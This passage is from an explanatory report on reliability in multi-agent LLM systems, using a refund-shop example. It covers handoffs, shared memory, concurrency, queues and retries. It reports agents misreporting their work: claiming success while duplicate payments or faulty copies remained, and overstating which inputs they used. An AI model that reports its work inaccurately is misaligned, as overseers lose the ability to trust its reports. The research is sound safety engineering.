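To test whether damaged handoffs could be repaired, Sun and colleagues ran 64 of them through each of two executor set-ups, giving 128 runs per test. Before the repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. After the researchers restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2 percent and forbidden actions fell to zero. The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the fields.

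A related test used newly written handoffs and restored one field at a time. With no field restored, executors chose a forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time. Restoring only the prerequisite reduced this to 73.4 percent, while restoring only the stop status reduced it to zero. Telling an agent that an approval was missing therefore did little unless the handoff also included an instruction to stop. In the refund system, "awaiting employee approval" would be a weaker message than "do not pay until an employee approves".

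### How a safe action can hide the damage

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executors to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and stricter instructions reduced them to zero. But 95.3 percent of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker, which a check of only the final actions would have missed.

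This matters when more than one agent uses the same handoff. Suppose the supervisor describes the missing approval as a formality, but the billing worker's instructions require it to check for approval before every payment. The billing worker doesn't pay, so the error seems contained. But the notification worker, which has no such instructions, reads the same handoff and emails the customer that the money is on its way. The shop then has to withdraw that promise, even though its payment check worked.

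An easy final test can also hide the damage. In another part of the study, a light summary deactivated 25 percent of blockers without causing any forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff, with one further simulated step, deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions 54.2 percent of the time. A developer who checked only for forbidden actions after the light summary would have missed the problem, but comparing the handoff with the original requirement would have revealed it before it affected an action.

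### Facts survive better than the rules about them

Some rules restrict what agents may say rather than do. The refund case might include an internal note about suspected fraud, marked for staff only. If the note reaches the notification worker without that marking, the worker could repeat it to the customer.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well such restrictions survive a handoff. They wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed, sensitive information it didn't need, and rules about who could see that information. A language model scored how well the facts and rules survived the handoff, from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully preserved).

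| Model | Rules, ordinary handoff | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, ordinary handoff | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, between 25 and 39 percent of the rules disappeared completely, while none of the facts did. That limit is very tight, and with 40 words the rules scored between 0.71 and 0.92. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same measurement on 493 records that other researchers had written, the score for rules fell to 0.28 under compression. The models may treat rules as less important than facts, but the cause is unclear. Moving the rules from a section labelled as context to one labelled as instructions made no consistent difference.

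Once a handoff drops a rule, the next agent is unlikely to reinvent it. In 40 handoffs that Wang and colleagues generated from material with no stated restriction, models added a restriction only three times.

The wording of a surviving rule also made a large difference. In the next test, the sensitive information was always in the handoff and only the rule changed. The table shows how many outputs out of 48 revealed the information to the wrong audience.

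| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite request not to disclose it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts include only close matches to the sensitive wording. A second method that also detected paraphrases found more leaks but the same sharp drop after "use discretion". As with Sun and colleagues' blockers, a vague reminder protected much less than a clear restriction.

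Models can leak sensitive information even without a handoff. In a control test, a single agent saw the original material and the full rules, yet GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. With a handoff that placed an explicit rule beside the sensitive information, GPT-5-mini leaked in two cases and DeepSeek in one. This suggests that a well-written handoff can be safer than giving a weaker model all the original material and rules. A stronger model with access to the raw transcript leaked once in 48 cases, so better models may need less help.

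Counting leaks can also make a handoff look better than it is. Wang and colleagues passed information through three handoffs, with each agent recalling only part of what it had received. Between the first and third handoffs, the score for rules fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek. Leaks sometimes became less frequent because later agents had lost both the rule and the sensitive information.

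### A structured handoff for the refund

A structured handoff can protect the details most likely to disappear by giving each its own field. The supervisor might send the policy worker the following:

| Field | Content | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 1042 | The case exists and is open |
| Sender and receiver | Supervisor, policy worker | Both are known agents that may exchange this kind of task |
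| Task | Decide whether the refund is allowed | The task is on a fixed list |
| Customer's words | "My kettle has stopped working and I'd like my money back." | The text matches the stored message |
| Purchase date | 2026-09-04 | It is a real date and not in the future |
| Date as recorded | 09/04/2026 | The text matches the order record |
| Source | Order record 1042 | The record exists and the receiver can open it |
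| Payment status | Stopped | The value is "stopped" or "cleared" |
| Condition for payment | Policy worker confirms that the refund is allowed | The field is not empty |
| Who can clear it | Policy worker | This agent has the right to do so |
| Until then | Make no payment; send doubtful cases to an employee | The action is on a permitted list |
| Who may see the fraud note | Supervisor, policy worker | All names are on the list of agents |

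Quoting the customer's own words guards against the kind of rewriting that turned a question about a possible refund into a request for one. The four payment fields follow Sun and colleagues' description of a blocker, and the last field keeps the fraud note together with the rule about it. These fields should stay with the case when it moves on, because the billing worker needs to know about the stop as much as the policy worker does.

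The exchange then has four steps:

1. The supervisor's model fills in the fields as part of a tool call. Where possible, ordinary software copies exact values such as the case number and the recorded date, so that the model can't alter them.
2. Software validates the fields. If the purchase date is missing or reads "early September", the software returns an error to the supervisor before the policy worker starts.
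3. The policy worker reads the handoff and accepts the task, asks a question or returns the task with a reason.
4. The supervisor's side logs what it sent, and the policy worker's side logs what it received and how it responded. If the two versions differ, the developer knows that a filter or a length limit removed something on the way.

Developers have to check how much of a handoff their toolkit validates. In OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit, a developer can define a small set of typed values to send with a handoff, such as a reason and a priority. If the developer defines them with Zod, a library for describing and checking data, the toolkit validates the values before passing them to the developer's own code. If the developer uses a plain JSON Schema, the toolkit only shows the model which values to provide and doesn't validate them. Either way, the receiving agent gets the conversation history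 as its main input unless the developer filters it. The agent can therefore still rely on a mistaken remark from earlier in the conversation, even if the fields are carefully designed.

### Asking before starting

An agent that notices a gap in a handoff should be able to ask about it. Otherwise it has to guess or give the task back. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request for a computer model of a cube under pressure. One model immediately wrote a 193-line program, assuming that the cube was made of steel and had 10-millimetre sides. With an agent placed in front to complete the specification, the system first asked about the size, material, load and several other points.

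MarkovSim, a system for engineering simulations, has three agents that work in sequence. The first specifies the problem, the second plans the simulation and the third carries it out. They pass on files with a fixed structure, but not their internal messages. The specification consists of text plus any drawings and data files it refers to. Each step of the plan gives an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. The first agent compares the request with a checklist and asks an engineer only for missing information that the planner needs at that stage. Later agents can ask for further details when they become relevant.

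The system passed 16 of 18 test runs, with a stronger AI model playing the engineer. The whole design produced that result, including its repeated checks of the simulation, so it doesn't measure how much the handoffs contributed. One weakness is that the agent carrying out the plan does not receive the original specification, so it depends on each step of the plan being complete. The main protection against omissions in the plan is the engineer's approval.

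A receiver can ask a question only if the software keeps the task open while it waits for the answer. VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff* describes A2A's "input-required" status as a request for clarification, after which work on the same task can resume. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists "rejected" as a final state, along with completed, failed and cancelled. To try again after a rejection, the sender would open a new task and refer to the old one.

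LangChain's subagents make this a little awkward, because each call normally starts with a clean context. If the policy worker ends its turn with a question about whether the date puts the day or the month first, the supervisor must resend the case with its answer. LangChain also offers interrupts, which pause a worker mid-task to get an answer from the user, then let it continue from the same point.

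None of this helps if the receiver sees nothing to ask about. A blank purchase date can prompt the policy worker to ask, but "4 September 2026" looks complete. The worker is more likely to ask if the handoff also contains 09/04/2026, and the shop could instruct it to ask whenever a recorded date can be read two ways.

### What can a schema check?

A schema defines a handoff's fields and their types, so it can ensure that information is present and has the right form. In an example from LangChain, the software prevents a support agent from processing a refund until the agent has collected a warranty number and the number is in the system's state. If the program also looks the number up, it can confirm that the warranty exists, but not that the product broke in the way the customer describes.

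Wang and colleagues' most successful test shows both the value of typed fields and this limit. They gave each fact in a handoff an allowlist, a field naming the audiences that could see it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 cases each, and Qwen leaked in four. But the researchers made the lists from their own answer key. A real system would have to work out the permitted audiences itself, and could get them wrong.

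When Wang and colleagues deliberately reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, as many as with no rule. DeepSeek leaked in 38 and Qwen in 35. The fields still had the right structure, so a format check would have accepted them. Leaks were rarer when only some of the audience labels were wrong. With 5 percent wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek three times. With 30 percent wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked 11 times and DeepSeek 15, and the agents also completed fewer tasks.

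Instructing agents to preserve the rules was less reliable than using correct lists. Under such instructions, GPT-5-mini leaked information in 58 of 288 outputs, and DeepSeek in 42. Deleting known sensitive phrases removed every exact match, but two outside reviewers, working independently, both judged that 10 of 130 outputs still revealed the information in other words. A typed field therefore seems worth having for rules about who may see something, provided somebody verifies its content.

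The misread refund date presents the same difficulty, since it passes every check on its field. Converting it to the standard format also removes a clue to the mistake, because 2026-09-04 has only one reading. Software can confirm that the neighbouring field, 09/04/2026, matches the order record, but it can't tell which number is the month unless someone has recorded the shop's date format. Deciding whether a well-formed claim is true takes a separate check against other evidence. The schema can ensure that this evidence is still there when an agent or employee checks the claim.

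## Does a shared state contain errors or deliver them to everyone?

The shop could keep the purchase date in one case record that all the agents read and write, instead of repeating it in every handoff. Agents would then have a single place to find the latest version of the date. But if the billing worker mistakenly enters 4 September, the supervisor, the policy worker and the notification worker all read the wrong date directly from the record.

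### Four kinds of shared record

The simplest shared record is a state object, a set of named fields that software keeps for the whole run. In LangGraph, an agent ends its turn by returning an update to some of the fields. Each field has a merge rule, or reducer, that determines how the software applies the update, such as by replacing the old value, appending to a list or adding to a total. LangChain describes a shared list of messages as the most common way for agents to communicate. Developers can have agents add all their intermediate steps to the list or only their final results.

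A blackboard can replace direct messages between agents. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board and keep no separate memories. One agent looks for contradictions among the entries and names the agents that should discuss them. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) also uses the board to assign work. The main agent posts a request for data without choosing who should answer it, and each of the other agents manages some of the files. This design scored 13 to 57 percent higher than the best alternative, but the tests measured solved problems and did not measure how errors spread.

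Programming agents often share a file store, such as a folder of code that they all edit. The fourth kind is an append-only event log, to which agents add entries but never change old ones. Software works out the current state by replaying the log from the start. A log for the refund case might look like this:

| Event | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing worker | Purchase date is 4 September 2026, from order record 1042 |
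| 2 | Policy worker | Refund allowed, relying on event 1 |
| 3 | Employee | Purchase date is 9 April 2026, replacing event 1 |

After event 3, the rebuilt state contains the right date, but it still contains "refund allowed" unless the replay rules withdraw entries that relied on event 1.

*ESAA* (2026) used a log like this for a software project with four agents working at once, and replaying its 86 events reproduced the same state. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a replay reuses stored model and tool answers and makes no new model calls. A matching replay confirms that the state follows from the log, but if the log contains a misread date, every replay will reproduce it.

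Agents don't have to read the whole log. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for programmers who switch between several AI assistants. Ordinary code turns the log into short summaries of decisions and open tasks, and an assistant can request a particular stretch of events. Keeping a log adds little delay. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond, far less than a model call.

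### Agents can still hold different versions

Agents that share a record can still work from different facts. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of four agents fixing a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two read a shared description of the database when it specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to specify SQLite, and the first two finish their work for the wrong database without any error message.

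Reading an entry copies it into the agent's context window, where the copy stays the same even if the record changes. If an employee corrects the date to 9 April after the policy worker has read 4 September, the policy worker will continue with the old date unless it reads the record again or software notifies it.

Errors also seldom stay within one part of the system, such as the task record or the messages between agents. They did so in only 10 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

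### When every agent gets the same error

Yu and colleagues compared the effect of giving an error to one agent with that of giving it to all of them. They used questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and ran each question twice, with and without a planted factual error, keeping everything else the same. The error went either to every agent that read the shared task input (common exposure) or to only one agent (localised exposure).

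Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points under common exposure, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points under localised exposure. The largest of the three Qwen models was the most accurate on clean inputs in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure, perhaps partly because its accuracy started higher.

The workflow also affected how far accuracy fell. With the 14-billion-parameter model, common exposure cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a workflow with a few rounds of feedback. One of the six workflows was hierarchical, but Yu and colleagues show its results only as bars in a chart, without separate numbers. Their averages are therefore good evidence for limiting how many agents read a false claim, but little evidence on whether a supervisor helps.

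The comparison combines two effects, since under common exposure more agents read the error and fewer have a clean copy of the facts that could contradict it. An error in the task input is also more like a wrong order record than a mistake the billing worker enters halfway through, because agents that have already finished won't see the later mistake.

Correct information may not need to reach every agent either. In another test, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to a single agent, chosen with their model of how errors spread. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no evidence, with 16 percent more tokens. When every agent received the evidence instead, accuracy was 2 points higher with one Qwen model and 4 points lower with another, and token use was far higher. The third model did noticeably better when all its agents had the evidence.

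### Predicting the damage

That choice relies on the path-based model described earlier. Yu and colleagues measure how an error changes what each agent reads and writes, multiply these effects along each path to the final answer, and add the results across all paths.

Suppose two workers report to a supervisor, and an error of size 1 enters the system. Each worker carries 0.6 of the error into its report, each report has a weight of 0.5 in what the supervisor reads, and the supervisor carries 0.8 of any change into the final answer. If one worker receives the error, the predicted effect is

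0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

If both workers receive it, their paths add up to 0.48. If the supervisor also reads the false entry directly, with a weight of 0.3, that adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, bringing the total to 0.72. In this invented example, putting the error in a record that all three read triples its effect.

The full model tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, invented content, departures from the sources and irrelevant material. Each number in the example becomes a four-by-four table, so the model can represent a factual error in an agent's input leading to invented content in its output.

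The model's rank correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that used the same four scores but predicted the final answer without modelling the agents in between. In a wider test on ten sets of questions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the size of the effect was again harder to predict. For questions on photosynthesis, for example, the correlation was 0.82, but the predictions were off by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

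One weakness is that the AI judge that scored the errors was told which error the researchers had planted and instructed to ignore that information. This could have influenced the scores used to train and test the prediction model. Yu and colleagues also run a version of the method backwards to locate a faulty agent rather than predict damage.

### A false entry with nothing beside it

Agents tend to treat what they find in a shared memory as true. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents read fictional sources for six rounds and propose claims for a shared memory. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. The researchers ran the test with four models, including Claude Opus 5.

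When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. It declined to answer in all 1,551 tests where the store had accepted nothing. The agent recognised missing information but not false information, and it had no other source to consult, like a notification worker that can read only the case record.

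A true entry beside the false one helped a great deal. In 160 such tests, 15 percent of answers gave only the false value and another 29 percent gave both. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 5 mentioning the false value in 16 percent of its tests and Qwen3.5-9B in 60 percent. With three or more false entries beside one true entry, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42 percent.

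This is a reason to keep contradictory entries visible until someone resolves them, as Hearsay-II did. If the policy worker reads the date in the order record as 9 April and a merge rule replaces it with the billing worker's 4 September, the rule deletes the evidence most likely to protect the next reader from the error. But all the tests in which a true entry competed with a false one used one type of scenario, where an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

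Often no other agent can add a competing entry to the shared state. *BusMA* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which one agent's web search returned wrong information about a molecule's symmetry. The agent wrote it to shared memory, and the coordinating agent put it in the final answer. Only the first agent had search tools, so the others could not check what it found.

### Which claims should the record accept?

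Li and colleagues also tested rules for deciding which proposed claims enter the store. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

| Accept a claim if | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes it | 100% | 100% |
| A cited source supports it and no contradiction is in view | 67% | 53% |
| An AI judge approves it | 47% | 44% |
| At least two sources support it, not counting near-copies | 25% | 11% |
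| A current, authoritative source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12% | 35% |

The AI judge rejected about half of all claims and accepted true ones no more often than false ones. Requiring two sources was stricter, but it rejected true claims more often than false ones. Only the rule about authoritative sources accepted a larger share of true claims than of false ones. Across the four models, that rule limited false answers to 6–9 percent of tests. Where a correct answer existed, 58–65 percent of answers were correct.

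That rule checks what type of source a claim cites, not whether the claim is right. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register, 70 percent of answers repeated it. The misread purchase date would probably also pass, because it comes from the shop's own order record.

Counting sources is difficult because agents copy each other. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes treating repeated observations as correlated evidence instead of votes, so that three messages giving the date as 4 September would not count three times. In Li and colleagues' tests, such rules blocked word-for-word copies, but when the copy was reworded, 65 to 72 percent of answers repeated the false claim. Even a rule given perfect information about who had copied whom accepted false claims from two independent sources about as often as true ones.

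Copying within the team added few false entries to the shared store. When Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading the store, the Claude agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, but false entries fell only from 28 to 27. The store accepted every claim in this test. Repetition could do more harm if the store accepted claims based on how many agents supported them, which Li and colleagues did not test.

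### How an update disappears

A shared record can become wrong even if every agent reads and calculates correctly. Suppose another customer has a £100 order, and the record shows how much the shop can still refund. Two billing workers handle separate complaints about the order at the same time.

| Step | First worker | Second worker | Balance in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads £100 | | £100 |
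| 2 | | Reads £100 | £100 |
| 3 | Refunds £30 and writes £70 | | £70 |
| 4 | | Refunds £50 and writes £50 | £50 |

The shop has refunded £80, so the balance should be £20. The second worker has overwritten the first worker's change, an error programmers call a lost update. The record now allows another £50 in refunds, which would bring the total to £130 on a £100 order.

In a small test, Khan had four agents write to the same entry, with only the last write kept, and changes silently disappeared in all 20 trials. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, found the same problem with files. They gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming tasks each. When the agents chose their own tasks, they edited files simultaneously, replaced teammates' finished work and started tasks before the earlier ones they depended on. These teams had a median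 of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance. A supervisor could assign tasks in a similar way, though perhaps less well than the researchers did.

A merge rule can fix the balance. If the workers record "subtract £30" and "subtract £50" instead of a new total, the software reduces the £100 balance to £20 whichever change arrives first. An event log also works because it keeps both refunds. But if the workers refund £70 and £60, each refund is acceptable on its own and the merge correctly computes a balance of minus £30, yet the shop has already paid too much.

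Merging is harder with text. When Khan's agents all wrote to one shared text, a system that kept every contribution also kept the contradictions between them. Its results were contradictory in every trial, compared with 86 percent of trials when later writes replaced earlier ones.

### One writer is not always enough

Another protection is to let only one agent write each field. The billing worker would enter the purchase date and the policy worker the verdict, so neither could overwrite the other's entry. *L3M* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole log. Models, tools and people put their messages in a queue, and a single process adds them to the log.

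One drawback is that a policy worker that detects the wrong date cannot correct it. The policy worker needs a separate field for objections, and the billing worker or the supervisor must resolve each objection before any payment.

Having one writer per field also doesn't prevent outdated reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with two agents managing a group of online services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version, and the other had to create a trial copy of one of them. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, so it missed the copy. The second read the version number before the repair, so it copied the faulty version. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive customers. The agents never wrote to the same object, and running them one after the other, in either order, would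 have avoided the error.

### Version numbers and locks

A version number lets software detect when an agent has acted on an outdated entry. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), every file has a counter that rises by one with each change, and an agent writing to a file must state which version it read. If that file, or another file the agent relied on, has changed since then, the software rejects the write and shows the agent what changed. The agent also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

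For the £100 order, the software would reject the second worker's write, and the worker would then read £70 and write £20. But rejecting a write won't bring back money already paid, so the worker should reserve the amount in the record first and pay only if the reservation succeeds.

Some designs check for outdated reads only when an agent writes something. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that this misses agents that only read. In 3 percent of sessions with such an agent, its decision reached other agents without any check. In the refund system, a supervisor could read an old balance and tell the billing worker to pay. The paper recommends locking an entry before reading it if a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance for agents to work at the same time.

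Locks can remove most of the benefit of working in parallel, however. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten workloads that they chose because the agents would get in each other's way:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Fast | Only 13% of trials succeed |
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 1.04 times | Agents often wait for each other indefinitely |
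| Check at the end and start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | Uses 1.83 times as many tokens |
| Notify affected agents and let them repair their work | 1.4 times | Depends on the agent's judgement |

The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, fixes an order among the agents at the start. It notifies an agent when a change by an agent earlier in that order affects something it has read. The notified agent then decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. A fairly cheap model misjudged whether a change was relevant in 5 percent of trials. Software can undo many misplaced writes, but an action that can't be undone, such as a payment, has to wait until all the earlier agents have finished.

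For something as simple as a refund balance, the shop can instead give the billing workers a tool that checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one step. Ordinary software would hold the lock for only a fraction of a second, so the other worker wouldn't have to wait for a model call.

### Who may read an entry?

Developers can also limit which agents read which fields. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that set permissions by role and by field, and others that select which part of the memory each agent reads. In the refund system, only the supervisor and the policy worker would see the note about suspected fraud. The notification worker would see the purchase date only after a check.

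Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such limits could greatly reduce the damage from a false entry, but the limits also reduce the number of agents that might notice the error. The best agents to restrict are probably those that can act on a claim but cannot check it, such as the notification worker. The policy worker should be able to read both the claim and the order record.

Managing a shared memory involves more than permissions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways it can fail: private entries leak, outdated entries keep circulating, contradictions persist, and entries lose the record of where they came from.

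### Marking entries as unverified

The record can also distinguish newly written claims from those that have passed a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simple blackboard in which each entry has an author, a time and a confidence score. If two entries conflict, the one with the higher score wins. The score defaults to 1.0, the maximum. An agent that doesn't notice its mistake has no reason to lower it, and as Gupta's tests of gatekeepers showed, models can report complete confidence in wrong answers.

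Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, use stages instead. An agent's new entry is tentative, and most other agents' reads do not show it. To commit the entry, the software makes four checks:

1. The agent's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
2. The entry is valid at the current time.
3. It doesn't conflict with another entry. If it does, an out-of-date write fails, and otherwise the more trusted source wins. Conflicts between equally trusted sources go to a person.
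4. None of the entries it depends on is about to be withdrawn.

The software also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while relevant work is still tentative. A stricter setting requires the record to contain an entry marked safe to act on.

Across five models, agents using MemTX completed 76 to 96 percent of 90 test cases. MemTX came first with four models and was roughly level with the best alternative on the fifth, GPT-5.5. In 24 further refund cases, it was the only one of nine methods that never led any model to act irreversibly on a wrong value. The researchers built the cases around the kinds of failure MemTX is meant to prevent, so these figures don't show how well it would do in an ordinary shop.

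The misread date would probably pass all four checks, since the order system is a trusted source and no other entry contradicts it. "Committed" means only that the software found no problem. The stricter setting has another gap, because any entry marked safe will satisfy it, even one unrelated to the refund. In the refund case, the shop would do better to require a matching card payment before the purchase date counts as confirmed.

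### Recording where a claim came from

Provenance links each entry to its source and to the entries built on it. An agent can then see that the policy verdict and the draft email both depend on the billing worker's date. If someone later withdraws the date, software can also find everything that depended on it.

Agents do not reliably record these links themselves. In some of the MemTX tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without stating where it came from. All nine methods failed all of these tests, because the software could only follow links that the agent had declared. In Li and colleagues' study of shared memory, the agents running on Qwen never declared that a claim came from the common store.

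Khan's system instead has the server log every entry it delivers to an agent. A developer can tell from the log that the policy worker received the purchase date, but not whether it used the date. Asking the agents is also unreliable, since they overstated what they had used in 32 percent of cases according to an AI judge and 49 percent according to a human annotator. A cautious developer could treat everything an agent has read as a possible influence on its output. This would flag many entries needlessly but miss fewer that an error had reached.

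## What do message queues, timeouts and restarts protect against?

Handoffs and shared records rely on ordinary software to move information between agents, and that software can fail too. The billing worker may crash, the network may lose the worker's report, or the payment service may take ten minutes to answer. Message queues, timeouts and restarts can keep a refund case moving through such failures, but they do little about a wrong purchase date.

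### Posting a message instead of calling an agent

In the simplest design, the supervisor calls the billing worker directly and waits. If the worker isn't running, the call fails. With a message queue, the supervisor posts the task to separate software, called a broker, and continues with other work. When the billing worker is ready, it collects the task and posts its answer to the broker, so the two agents don't need to be running at the same time.

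A queue normally gives each message to one worker, while a topic sends a copy to every agent subscribed to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of agents that react when someone uploads a new document. In the refund system, the billing worker could publish the purchase date, and the policy and notification workers would both receive it. This is convenient, but it also means that an error in the message reaches several agents at once. In Yu and colleagues' tests, giving several agents the same error did far more damage than giving it to one agent.

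In January 2025 Microsoft rebuilt its AutoGen toolkit around asynchronous messages, which an agent sends without waiting for a reply. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, users of the earlier version had struggled with its architecture and had few ways to debug a run or intervene in it. The new version can trace messages and pause a conversation partway through. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), a message broker chooses the recipients by comparing each message with the interests that other agents have registered, using either a similarity score or an LLM. The topology can change with every message, so a developer can't tell from a diagram how far a wrong date might travel.

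### Delivering a message at least once

Amazon's queue service, SQS, lets another worker take over a job if the first one crashes. When a worker takes a message, SQS hides it from other workers for a set period, called the visibility timeout. The worker deletes the message after finishing the job, which serves as an acknowledgement. If the worker crashes before then, the message becomes available again when the timeout ends.

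The drawback is that a worker may receive the same message twice. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* warns that this can happen even during the timeout. A slow agent can also cause it. If the timeout is one minute and the billing worker needs 90 seconds of model calls, a second worker can pick up the refund while the first is still working on it. AWS's *Amazon SQS FAQs* describes a type of queue that keeps messages in order and provides exactly-once processing, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the payment service that the worker calls afterwards.

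### How a retry pays twice

Suppose a customer is owed £40, and the shop pays refunds by bank transfer.

| Step | Billing worker | Payment service | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests a £40 transfer | Pays £40 | £40 |
| 2 | Gets no reply, because the network lost it | | £40 |
| 3 | Assumes the request failed and sends it again | Pays £40 | £80 |

The worker can't tell from the timeout in step 2 whether the request never arrived, the service has paid, or the request is still waiting to run.

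An obvious precaution is to check the account before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74 percent of runs.

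Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a request in progress. A payment request may have vanished, or it may be due to run in an hour. Until it runs, every check shows no payment in either case. To guarantee a refund within ten minutes when the request has vanished, a worker must send a new one. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, it also sends a new one when the original is still due to run, and the customer gets paid twice.

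Waiting before the check helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and the rule was to wait an hour, every action happened exactly once in 84 percent of runs, at an average of 50 minutes per run.

### Making a repeat harmless

It is better to make the operation idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a case as closed is naturally idempotent, but sending money usually isn't. (Li's simulated refund tool happened to be safe to repeat, but the tool for charging customers was not.) An idempotency key, which is a label the worker attaches to the request, can make a payment safe to repeat. The payment service acts only on the first request with that label and returns the original result for later ones.

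Li compared tools that mostly lacked such keys with otherwise identical tools that all accepted them, using four models:

| What went wrong | Action duplicated, few tools accept keys | Action duplicated, all tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9% | 4% |
| Error message although the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Only half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
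| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98 percent of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Among 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress, none produced a duplicate.

Ordinary software could therefore create the key more safely than the model could. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. For the refund, the agent's identity and the time interval look risky. If a second billing worker takes over the task, or the retry falls into the next interval, the key changes and the shop may pay twice. A key based on the case number avoids both problems, as long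 as a case can have only one refund.

Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, before the model learns of the failure. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. A supervisor would seldom hear about the duplicate actions, since agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs that had one.

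### Keeping one failure from stopping everything

Some messages fail every time a worker tries to process them, perhaps because they contain something that crashes the program. Such a message could crash one worker after another. SQS can move it to a dead-letter queue after a set number of attempts, and AWS recommends using these queues to isolate messages for later analysis.

A circuit breaker does something similar for a whole service. It counts failed calls, and after, say, five in a row, it stops sending requests and immediately returns an error. A minute later it lets one request through as a test, and resumes normal service if that succeeds. Developers can also give each kind of work its own pool of resources. If refunds and deliveries have separate limits on simultaneous model calls, a payment outage that leaves every refund worker waiting won't hold up deliveries.

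All these mechanisms depend on a failure that software can detect, such as a missing reply, an error code or a crash. A billing worker that reads every date as month-first, even when the day comes first, still replies promptly and in the right format, so the circuit breaker lets its calls through and none of its messages end up in the dead-letter queue.

### Restarting a failed agent

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that applies Erlang's supervision trees to LLM agents. A main agent delegates work to seven specialists, each running as a supervised process with its own tools, message history and context window. Six are "permanent", which in Erlang means the supervisor always restarts them. The seventh is "transient", so the supervisor restarts it only after an abnormal exit. Over 23 days, supervision handled 714 model-call timeouts and several agent crashes without anyone stepping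 in.

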